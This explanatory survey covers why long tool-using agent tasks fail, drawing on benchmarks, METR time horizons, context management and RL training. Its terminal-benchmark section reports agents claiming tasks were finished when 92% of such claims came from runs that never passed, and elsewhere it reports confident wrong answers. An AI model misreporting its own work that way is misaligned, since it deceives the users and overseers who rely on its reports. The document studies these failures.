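*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 tasks set at a fictional retailer. The agent can't see the full list of 1,665 tools. It searches for tools by describing what information it has, what it wants, or both. For example, a question about a refund might give only a customer's details, so the agent has to find one tool that leads to an order number and another that uses the order number to look up the refund status. The benchmark's tasks are longer than this example. The shortest solution to each takes between five and nine calls, and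 agents take about 25 turns on average, including searches, with a limit of 100.

Only 185 of the tools do the basic work of the retailer. Another 925 are unreliable variants of these, such as an outdated version of the refund tool, with the problem stated in their descriptions. The table gives results for six of the ten models tested, with no tools blocked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Invalid calls |
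|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 19.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31.4 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 57.9 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 22.9 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 19.1 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 10.8 | 51.7% |

More than half of GPT-5.4-Mini's calls were invalid, so its score has little to do with planning. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model in Chen and colleagues' labelling, solved none of the tasks. It searched forward from known information almost 17 times as often as it searched backward from the information it needed. Searching only forward finds many tools the agent could call next, but gives little indication of which ones lead to the answer.

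Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B in detail. They counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that some valid solution needed. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never progressed again.

In failed attempts, 78% of unhelpful calls came after the agent had retrieved at least one tool that would have advanced the task. About three-quarters of the unhelpful calls used a tool from a recent search, while in 45% of the cases where a useful tool was available, it came from more than two searches earlier. This looks like the overlooked clue again, except that the agent overlooks a tool instead of a fact. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in the search results after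 the agent had gone off course, and agents often still didn't choose it.

### When a planned tool stops working

In a second set of runs, Liu and colleagues blocked tools that the agent needed. They always left at least one route to the answer, so every task remained solvable. In place of a blocked tool, the agent found one of three substitutes:

- a tool that returns an explicit error
- a tool that returns a wrong value without any error, such as "tuna" for a refund status
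- a tool with a similar name and a different purpose, such as one that returns the status of the order instead of the refund

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks when nothing was blocked, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The last figure reflects both the difficulty of abandoning the first route and the length of the remaining one, since longer tasks fail more often even when every tool works.

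The tools with a different purpose made up at most 3% of the substitutes that agents called. After an explicit error, no agent used the error message as a value in a later call, although some kept searching for tools that would have used the missing result. Wrong values returned without an error caused the most harm. GPT-5.4 used such a value in a later call 56% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B 75.5% of the time. Later calls could then be correctly formed but still depend on a false value.

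The four models failed in different ways. In 77% of its failures with nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 responded that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task could be solved. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 91% of its failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong answer in 59% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 82%. For a customer asking about a refund, "I couldn't find it" is much less harmful than a confident wrong answer, but the benchmark scores both as failures.

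Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times. The extra time improved most models by less than five points, even though the message also revealed that their answer was wrong.

The wording of an error message can make it harder for an agent to change course. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), whose title states its main finding, replays BFCL tasks up to a chosen call and makes that call fail in one of seven ways. When the failure is an expired login, the original message recommends a terminal command that the agent can't run, while the rewritten message names the login tool that the agent has. Some failures to replan may therefore come from misleading feedback.

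### How far this applies to newer models

Of the three errors, failure to recover from a tool problem is the best documented in recent models. *PlanBench-XL* shows it in GPT-5.4, and most failures in Microsoft's tests, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, began with it. GPT-5.4 isn't a weak model, since it roughly matched Claude Opus 5 on single attempts in those tests, but its difficulties with blocked tools may not be typical of the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 50% more tasks than GPT-5.4 when no tools were blocked, and the detailed analysis of failures doesn't include it.

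GPT-5.4's use of false values is the closest evidence for wrong expectations, but it is indirect. A model might correctly predict a normal refund status and still fail to compare that prediction with the status it received.

It is unclear whether forgotten clues have become less common. *ACCORD*'s labels cover only GPT-5-mini and come from different benchmarks than the 71.1% for GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 10.8 points on AppWorld's challenge tasks from the same method, so missing or overlooked information probably caused a good part of its failures too. Neither *ACCORD* nor *PlanBench-XL* tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft's results for those two models do not distinguish forgotten facts from wrong expectations.

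## How does success change with the length of a task?

Success falls as a task gets longer, because the agent has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. In the simplest mathematical model, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes half of its 69-step tasks. Real agents can do better by repairing errors, or worse if one error leads to another. By late 2026, the strongest models could complete software tasks that take a person about a week, but they still failed at many ordinary projects.

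### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and any error ruins the task. The chance of success is then $p^n$. For the file task with six calls, that would be 94% at $p = 0.99$. To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set $p^n$ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

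The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

| Success per step | 80% length | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 2 steps | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can complete. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial in a test of single steps, but it raises the length of task that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that progress can appear to slow on benchmarks of short tasks while the length of the tasks models can complete still grows exponentially.

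The model assumes that errors are permanent, but agents can often repair them. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, its rate of fatal errors falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. At $p = 0.99$, an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors has a 50% length of about 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Better repair seems to explain part of the recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

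Repairing errors also adds steps to a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length that a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into an eighty-step run. Some runs are long because they went wrong, so a chart of success against steps taken would exaggerate the effect of task length.

Steps also differ in risk. In that study's main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the run, when it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Unlike a failed search, which the agent can repeat, the message cannot be unsent.

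### When the plan and the facts are supplied

The formula also assumes that an error leaves the agent's later accuracy unchanged. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

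Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point by turn 15 implies an average success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn.

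The first turn is easier than later turns because the total starts at zero, so the models only have to copy the number they look up. Their near-perfect score on it is therefore weak evidence that they could reliably do a turn that requires addition. However, the models did much better when looking up numbers and adding them were separate tasks, so combining the two caused at least part of the difficulty.

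Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect when the history was entirely correct, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, because a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

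Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed from its first mistake, and until then the history contained no errors. The effect matters when an agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL had trained them to get the right result instead of continuing the text, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they worked on each turn afresh. Telling a model to check its previous total was less effective. Some models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

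In another test, models received many words at once and could reason at length before giving the total. The table shows the largest number of words for which each model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the success rate per step that would produce this result.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
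| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

All four models would look perfect in a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't complete more than six.

This tests careful bookkeeping, and an agent with a calculator wouldn't need to do the sum itself. Evidence from real agent tasks is less exact. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Their criteria included overlong plans and misjudged progress that followed from earlier errors. However, an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own mistakes, or it may be unable to find a better approach.

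### Measuring length in human time

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing different tasks, because one command can rename a file or rebuild a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

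$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a person, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as $t$ increases. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

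The table shows how quickly horizons have grown. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
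| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, so the January figures are approximate. The intervals widen as the models improve, because the suite had few tasks hard enough for them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The rest were estimates. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

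METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The average doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

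The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human task times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

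The same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

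### How much shorter is the 80% horizon?

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. On METR's original task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. GPT-5's figures, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was 25% of the 50% horizon for Claude and 18% for GPT-5.

These ratios depend heavily on the fitted curve. In a March 2026 analysis, METR explains that failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to GPT-5, its ratio would rise from 18% to 56%.

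METR cannot measure a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 note, it estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

A theory of how success declines could fill in the levels of reliability that nobody has measured. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then follows the rule

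$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

so the horizon $h$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the step-by-step model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this rule, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of about 13 hours with 80% reliability and tasks of about 35 minutes with 99% reliability. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, assuming horizons double every seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

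The constant hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord also found that people did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. This may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, or because the figures mix strong and weak workers, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

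A mix of easy and hard tasks can create the same illusion. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last column extrapolates from the average success rate at one hour, assuming a constant hazard.

| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
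| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The risk in this example is constant within every task, but the average success rate declines more and more slowly, as if the agent became safer with practice. This happens because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

METR's data contain this kind of mixture. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

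In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves can't support that conclusion either. A slowly falling curve may come from a declining risk within each task, or equally from tasks of varying difficulty in which the risk is constant or even rising.

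Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. In the example above, an agent that attempts the same one-hour task twice will succeed both times on 87% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 56%. That is exactly its success rate on a single two-hour task. Zhao proves that this match holds for any mixture of difficulty if the risk is constant. If the risk rises during a task, two separate one-hour attempts are safer than one two-hour attempt, and the agent will do better on the pair. In symbols,

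$$\Pr(\text{two successes at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\, t)$$

where $k$ is 1 for a constant risk, above 1 for a rising one and below 1 for a declining one.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no model with a clearly declining risk. For all five of the strongest models in METR's original dataset, including o3 and GPT-5, the estimates suggested a rising risk. The newer dataset gave the same result for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison. But when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks with measured human times, the result no longer held for any strong model.

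The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If long tasks are harder per hour from the start, the calculation will show a rising risk even if the agent's accuracy never declines. For models such as o3 and GPT-5, which reason before they answer, this explanation is at least as plausible as self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues did not find in the reasoning models they tested. Settling the question would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

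### Three-hour runs in a terminal

Broader tests of long tasks give less favourable results than METR's horizons. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks in a terminal, a window for typing commands, with up to three hours for each task. The tasks include repairing scientific software, reproducing experiments, playing long games, and working out what an unknown program does from examples of its output. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the test software recorded scores every half hour.

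The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored at least 0.95 on 48.1% of the tasks and received full marks on 42.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.95 on 41.6%, and Kimi K3, in third place, on 22.1%. On 24 tasks, no model reached 0.95.

Success varied greatly by type of task, even with the same time limit. GPT-6 Astra reached a score of 0.95 on 24 of the 30 tasks that involved reconstructing a program from examples, but on only 13 of the other 47 tasks. Eight of the nine tasks on which no model scored above 0.2 required the agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis.

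The scoring method mattered just as much. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, the average across models was 0.65 with partial credit and 0.22 when only a complete solution counted. Requiring every part to be correct can produce a gap this large. If a project has ten independent parts and an agent gets each one right 86% of the time, it will average 86% in partial credit but complete only 22% of its projects.

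Agents often kept making progress for hours. Of the successful runs, 42% took more than an hour to reach a score of 0.95 and 21% took more than two, so they would have counted as failures in a shorter test. Agents lost progress less often. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier one, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can undo earlier work. Agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished, since 92% of their claims to have completed a task came from runs that never passed.

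Long runs are also expensive because the model has to process a growing history. By the benchmark's estimates, a success in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first, though discounts for repeated text would reduce the difference.

### The same work inside a larger project

HandsOffBench, a benchmark from December 2026, tests agents on whole projects made up of subtasks. The best setup completed 38.5% of the subtasks but none of the projects. That result isn't surprising in itself, because if each subtask independently had a 38.5% chance of success, a project with only five subtasks would succeed less than 1% of the time.

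A more informative result is that agents did worse on the same subtasks inside a project than in isolation. If the subtasks were independent, the setting wouldn't matter. But inside a project, the agent starts each subtask with the files, records and decisions from its earlier work. It may also have to search a much longer history for key clues, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from earlier mistakes.

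Software development shows a similar pattern. OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, describes EvoClaw, a benchmark in which each change to a program builds on the previous ones. Leading agents often score above 80% on isolated coding tasks, but in EvoClaw's continuous setting the best overall score in the first release was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully resolved more than 13.37% of the tasks. Agents could usually make the next change but struggled to keep the rest of the program working as it became more complicated.

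### Two very different scores on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can carry out long tasks on a computer desktop. The best score in June 2026 was 20.6%. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of this increase may be real, since the models are newer and OpenAI used its own test conditions. But switching from counting only finished tasks to giving partial credit could account for most of it. On the reconstruction tasks, the gap between scores under these two rules was nearly as large. The June score and OpenAI's figures therefore shouldn't be read as a trend unless both use the same scoring rule.

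### How a week-long horizon fits with failed projects

METR's tasks differ from ordinary projects in ways that favour agents. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check most of the results. The human completion times are also based on people who are new to the work, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. They would need longer than an employee who already knows the project, so an agent with a horizon of one week may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a week.

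Horizons in other fields may be far shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and the use of computer programs. Horizons grew at similar rates in these areas but differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in software and 2 hours in office administration, with a constant hazard in each, it would complete 84% of 10-hour software tasks but only 3% of 10-hour administrative ones.

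Work that passes an automatic test can also be unfit for use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents working on real issues from open-source software projects performed substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its employees on tasks taken from its own work, although two of the six lead the group's general index of AI capabilities. In one task in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

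Even in software, a model succeeds only about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. A company that needs 99% reliability could delegate only much shorter tasks, and it is hard to say how much shorter because real work varies in difficulty.

The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many of its parts depend on one another. A programmer might spend a week finding one fault in a program, and an agent can run the program after every attempt until the fault is gone. Organising a conference might also take a week but involve dozens of bookings, payments and messages. Many of these are hard to reverse, and each relies on dates and numbers from the others. An agent that is good at finding faults could still fail at organising a conference, for example by double-booking the main hall.

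## What helps agents keep hold of clues and plans?

Training a model on the kind of long task it will face has produced the largest gains. Changing what the model sees during a task also helps, especially when the model's context is short, but with strong models it often reduces the cost of a run more than it reduces failures. In one study, going back to retry uncertain steps nearly doubled success, but only because a reference answer showed when an attempt had failed.

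### Summaries, notes and folded subtasks

An agent that keeps its whole history will eventually run out of context, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. Suppose a user asks an assistant to reorder twelve chairs for the Leeds office, the same model as last time, to arrive by 14 December. The assistant reads her old invoices and emails, and the harness then summarises the search.

| In the full history | In the summary |
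|---|---|
| The user wants twelve chairs by 14 December | 12 chairs, by 14 December |
| The last order was for model K-214 in grey, at £86 each | K-214, grey, £86 each |
| Three other invoices are for desks | Nothing |
| The driver couldn't get the chairs through the front door and left them in the yard on Mill Street | Nothing |

Leaving out the desks does no harm. The driver's note looks just as irrelevant while the assistant is identifying a chair, so it is left out too. Twenty calls later, the assistant has to fill in a delivery address on the order form. It enters the front door, and nothing in its context suggests that a fact is missing.

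External notes reduce this risk. The harness saves the emails in a file and puts the file's name in the summary, so the assistant can read them again. But it will reread them only if it suspects they contain something about deliveries.

Context folding lets the model decide where to cut its history. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two extra tools. The `branch` tool opens a separate workspace for a subtask, and `return` closes it with a message about the outcome. The harness then removes the steps in the branch and leaves only the message. In the notation of the tool-calling loop, the model works from $\{I, F(H_t)\}$ instead of $\{I, H_t\}$, where $F$ replaces each finished branch with its message. A careless message would still lose the driver's note, but at least the model writes it when the subtask ends rather than when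 the context fills up.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods using Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters. They tested it on difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and on real software faults to repair from SWE-bench Verified. Each pair of figures gives the success rate before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| What the agent keeps | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
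|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32,000 tokens | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| Everything | 327,000 tokens | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summaries | 32,000 tokens, renewed up to ten times | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Results of finished branches | 32,000 tokens, up to ten branches | 42.0% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 56.4% |

With a short context, folding or summarising works much better than doing neither, partly because both let the agent process far more text in total. The choice between them matters less. After RL, the agent answered six more of the 150 research questions and fixed seven more of the 500 software faults with folding than with summaries, and both gaps could be chance. Before RL, folding did worse than keeping everything in a long context, apparently because the model was losing information it needed.

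### Two harnesses from 2026

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its harness divides a request into up to six subtasks. Each new subtask starts with the earlier answers and the names of any files, but not the steps that produced them. If the context still reaches 90% of its limit, the harness summarises older steps and keeps the original request and the latest steps. Finally, the model checks the finished work against the request and repairs any defects.

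They tested it with GLM-5.2, a large open model, on 104 everyday tasks that end in a document, a set of slides or something similar. A language model scored each result from 0 to 1.

| Parts switched on | Average score | Average time | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subtasks nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 2 |
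| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 5 |

The final check seems more efficient than subtasks, since it added as much in a fifth of the extra time. In one run, the agent had collected the text and picture for a presentation, but the subtask for editing the slides failed with a file error. The check detected that the presentation was missing, and the repair stage produced it.

However, the check can change a result only by triggering a repair. When it was the only part switched on, it triggered a repair on about four tasks, yet the number of zero scores fell by seven, so at least some of the improvement must have another cause. The most likely cause is chance, because the model ran at a temperature of 1.0, where results vary from run to run.

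Zheng and colleagues left summaries and notes on throughout the experiment, so it doesn't measure their effect. They report that agents couldn't complete tasks without them, but give no scores. Only 35 of the 104 tasks filled enough of the context to trigger a summary.

In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to manage the context of a larger one. The small model keeps, compresses or drops each earlier step, and puts a list of unresolved errors, constraints and pending goals at the top. The harness also keeps the full record, and the small model can treat a step differently later. In the chair example, the driver's note could reappear when the order form requires an address, if the small model linked it to the address field.

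The small model learned to compress some kinds of steps more often than others. When a test result came up for review, the model compressed it 3% of the time on average, compared with 39% for a step containing only reasoning. In one software task, it had condensed most of the history by turn 67 but kept a failed test command in the list at the top, because the agent had to deal with that failure next.

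The reviewer can also reject a proposed action if it can cite evidence from the history, but it should do so sparingly. In a preliminary test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that type commands, the agent scored 30.3% with a tolerant reviewer and 25.8% with a strict one.

On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared HarnessBridge with Terminus 2, the standard harness, using seven models. With HarnessBridge, each model solved between zero and four more tasks and read between 8% and 91% fewer tokens. GPT-5.4 solved 48 tasks with either harness but read about a tenth as much text with HarnessBridge. (The paper's text reports a gain of 11.2 percentage points for one Qwen model, but the results table shows 3.4.) The method therefore saves a lot of money, but the evidence that it prevents failures is weak.

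### Going back to an uncertain choice

An agent can have the right facts and still pick the wrong tool, and better summaries won't fix that. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) record how uncertain the model was at each step, so that a failed attempt can restart from the choice it was least sure of. They tested this on a simulated online shop with 1,000 tools, of which the reference plans use 253.

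At each step, the model chooses a tool ten times, and the agent uses the one with the most votes. If $p_k$ is the share of votes for tool $k$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is zero when all ten votes go to the same tool, 0.33 when they split nine to one, and 1.03 when five go to an order status tool, three to a parcel tracking tool and two to a refund status tool. When an attempt fails, the agent returns to the step with the highest entropy, tries another tool that received votes there, and redoes every later step. If that fails too, it moves to the next most uncertain step, up to five attempts.

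The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4. Reflexion has the model write advice to itself after a failure, and LATS explores a tree of possible actions.

| Method | Tasks solved | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 29.3% | 195 seconds |
| Reflexion | 44.7% | 766 seconds |
| LATS | 36.5% | 620 seconds |
| Entropy-guided branching | 54.0% | 718 seconds |

The comparison with Reflexion is the most informative because both methods allow retries and take about the same time. With a single attempt, entropy-guided branching solved only 32% of tasks, so almost all of its advantage over the ordinary agent comes from retries. But a retry starts only when the result doesn't match the reference answer. A real agent would need some other sign of failure and a way to undo its earlier actions.

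Wei and colleagues also supplied the plan, so the agent only had to choose a tool and its arguments for each step. This is easier than finding a new route when a tool stops working, as agents had to do in *PlanBench-XL*.

A model's uncertainty only partly predicts its mistakes. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tool choices that were wrong rose from 51% at the least uncertain steps to over 90% at the most uncertain. But the least uncertain group was so large that it contained 184 of the 349 wrong choices. A model that is confident in a wrong choice will rarely go back to the right step.

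Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-7B have exactly the same single-attempt success rate on the benchmark, 29.3%, although Claude chose the reference tool 66% of the time and Qwen 30%. Either one of these figures was copied incorrectly or success depends surprisingly little on choosing the reference tool.

### Which of fifty calls earned the reward?

Training could teach a model to make better choices without retries, but a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps were good. This is called the credit assignment problem. If an assistant makes 49 sensible calls and one with the wrong address, and the task fails, ordinary GRPO discourages all 50 equally.

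Over many attempts, sensible calls should still look better than the others because they appear more often in successes than in failures, but the difference can be tiny. If a good early call raises the chance of success from 30% to 33%, it takes about 1,900 attempts with the call and 1,900 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

Sun and colleagues added penalties for particular steps when they trained their folding agent. A failed tool call has a penalty $Q$ of −1. So do steps that fill more than half the context outside a branch, unless they open one. A branch that strays from its subtask has a penalty of −0.2. The advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

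$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(r_i + Q_{i,t},\, 0,\, 1) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same as in ordinary GRPO, and the clip function keeps the sum between 0 and 1.

If half the attempts in a group succeed, an ordinary step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1, a step in a straying branch +0.6 and a failed call −1. In a failed attempt, every step gets −1, with or without a penalty, because the clipped sum can't fall below zero. The method therefore separates good steps from bad ones only in successful attempts, and still discourages good steps in failed ones. With the penalties, the folding agent's score rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 56.4% to 58.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Each gain amounts to eight more tasks, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

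### A training recipe for travel plans

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several other training choices on TravelPlanner, the benchmark where trips must meet many conditions and GPT-4 had almost always failed. The team first trained three Qwen2.5 models by SFT on 1,198 successful trajectories, which averaged nine tool calls. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 1,000 new requests, using different rewards. The table shows how many of the 1,000 test plans met every condition.

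| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SFT | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| SFT, then RL with a reward only for complete success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| SFT, then RL with partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
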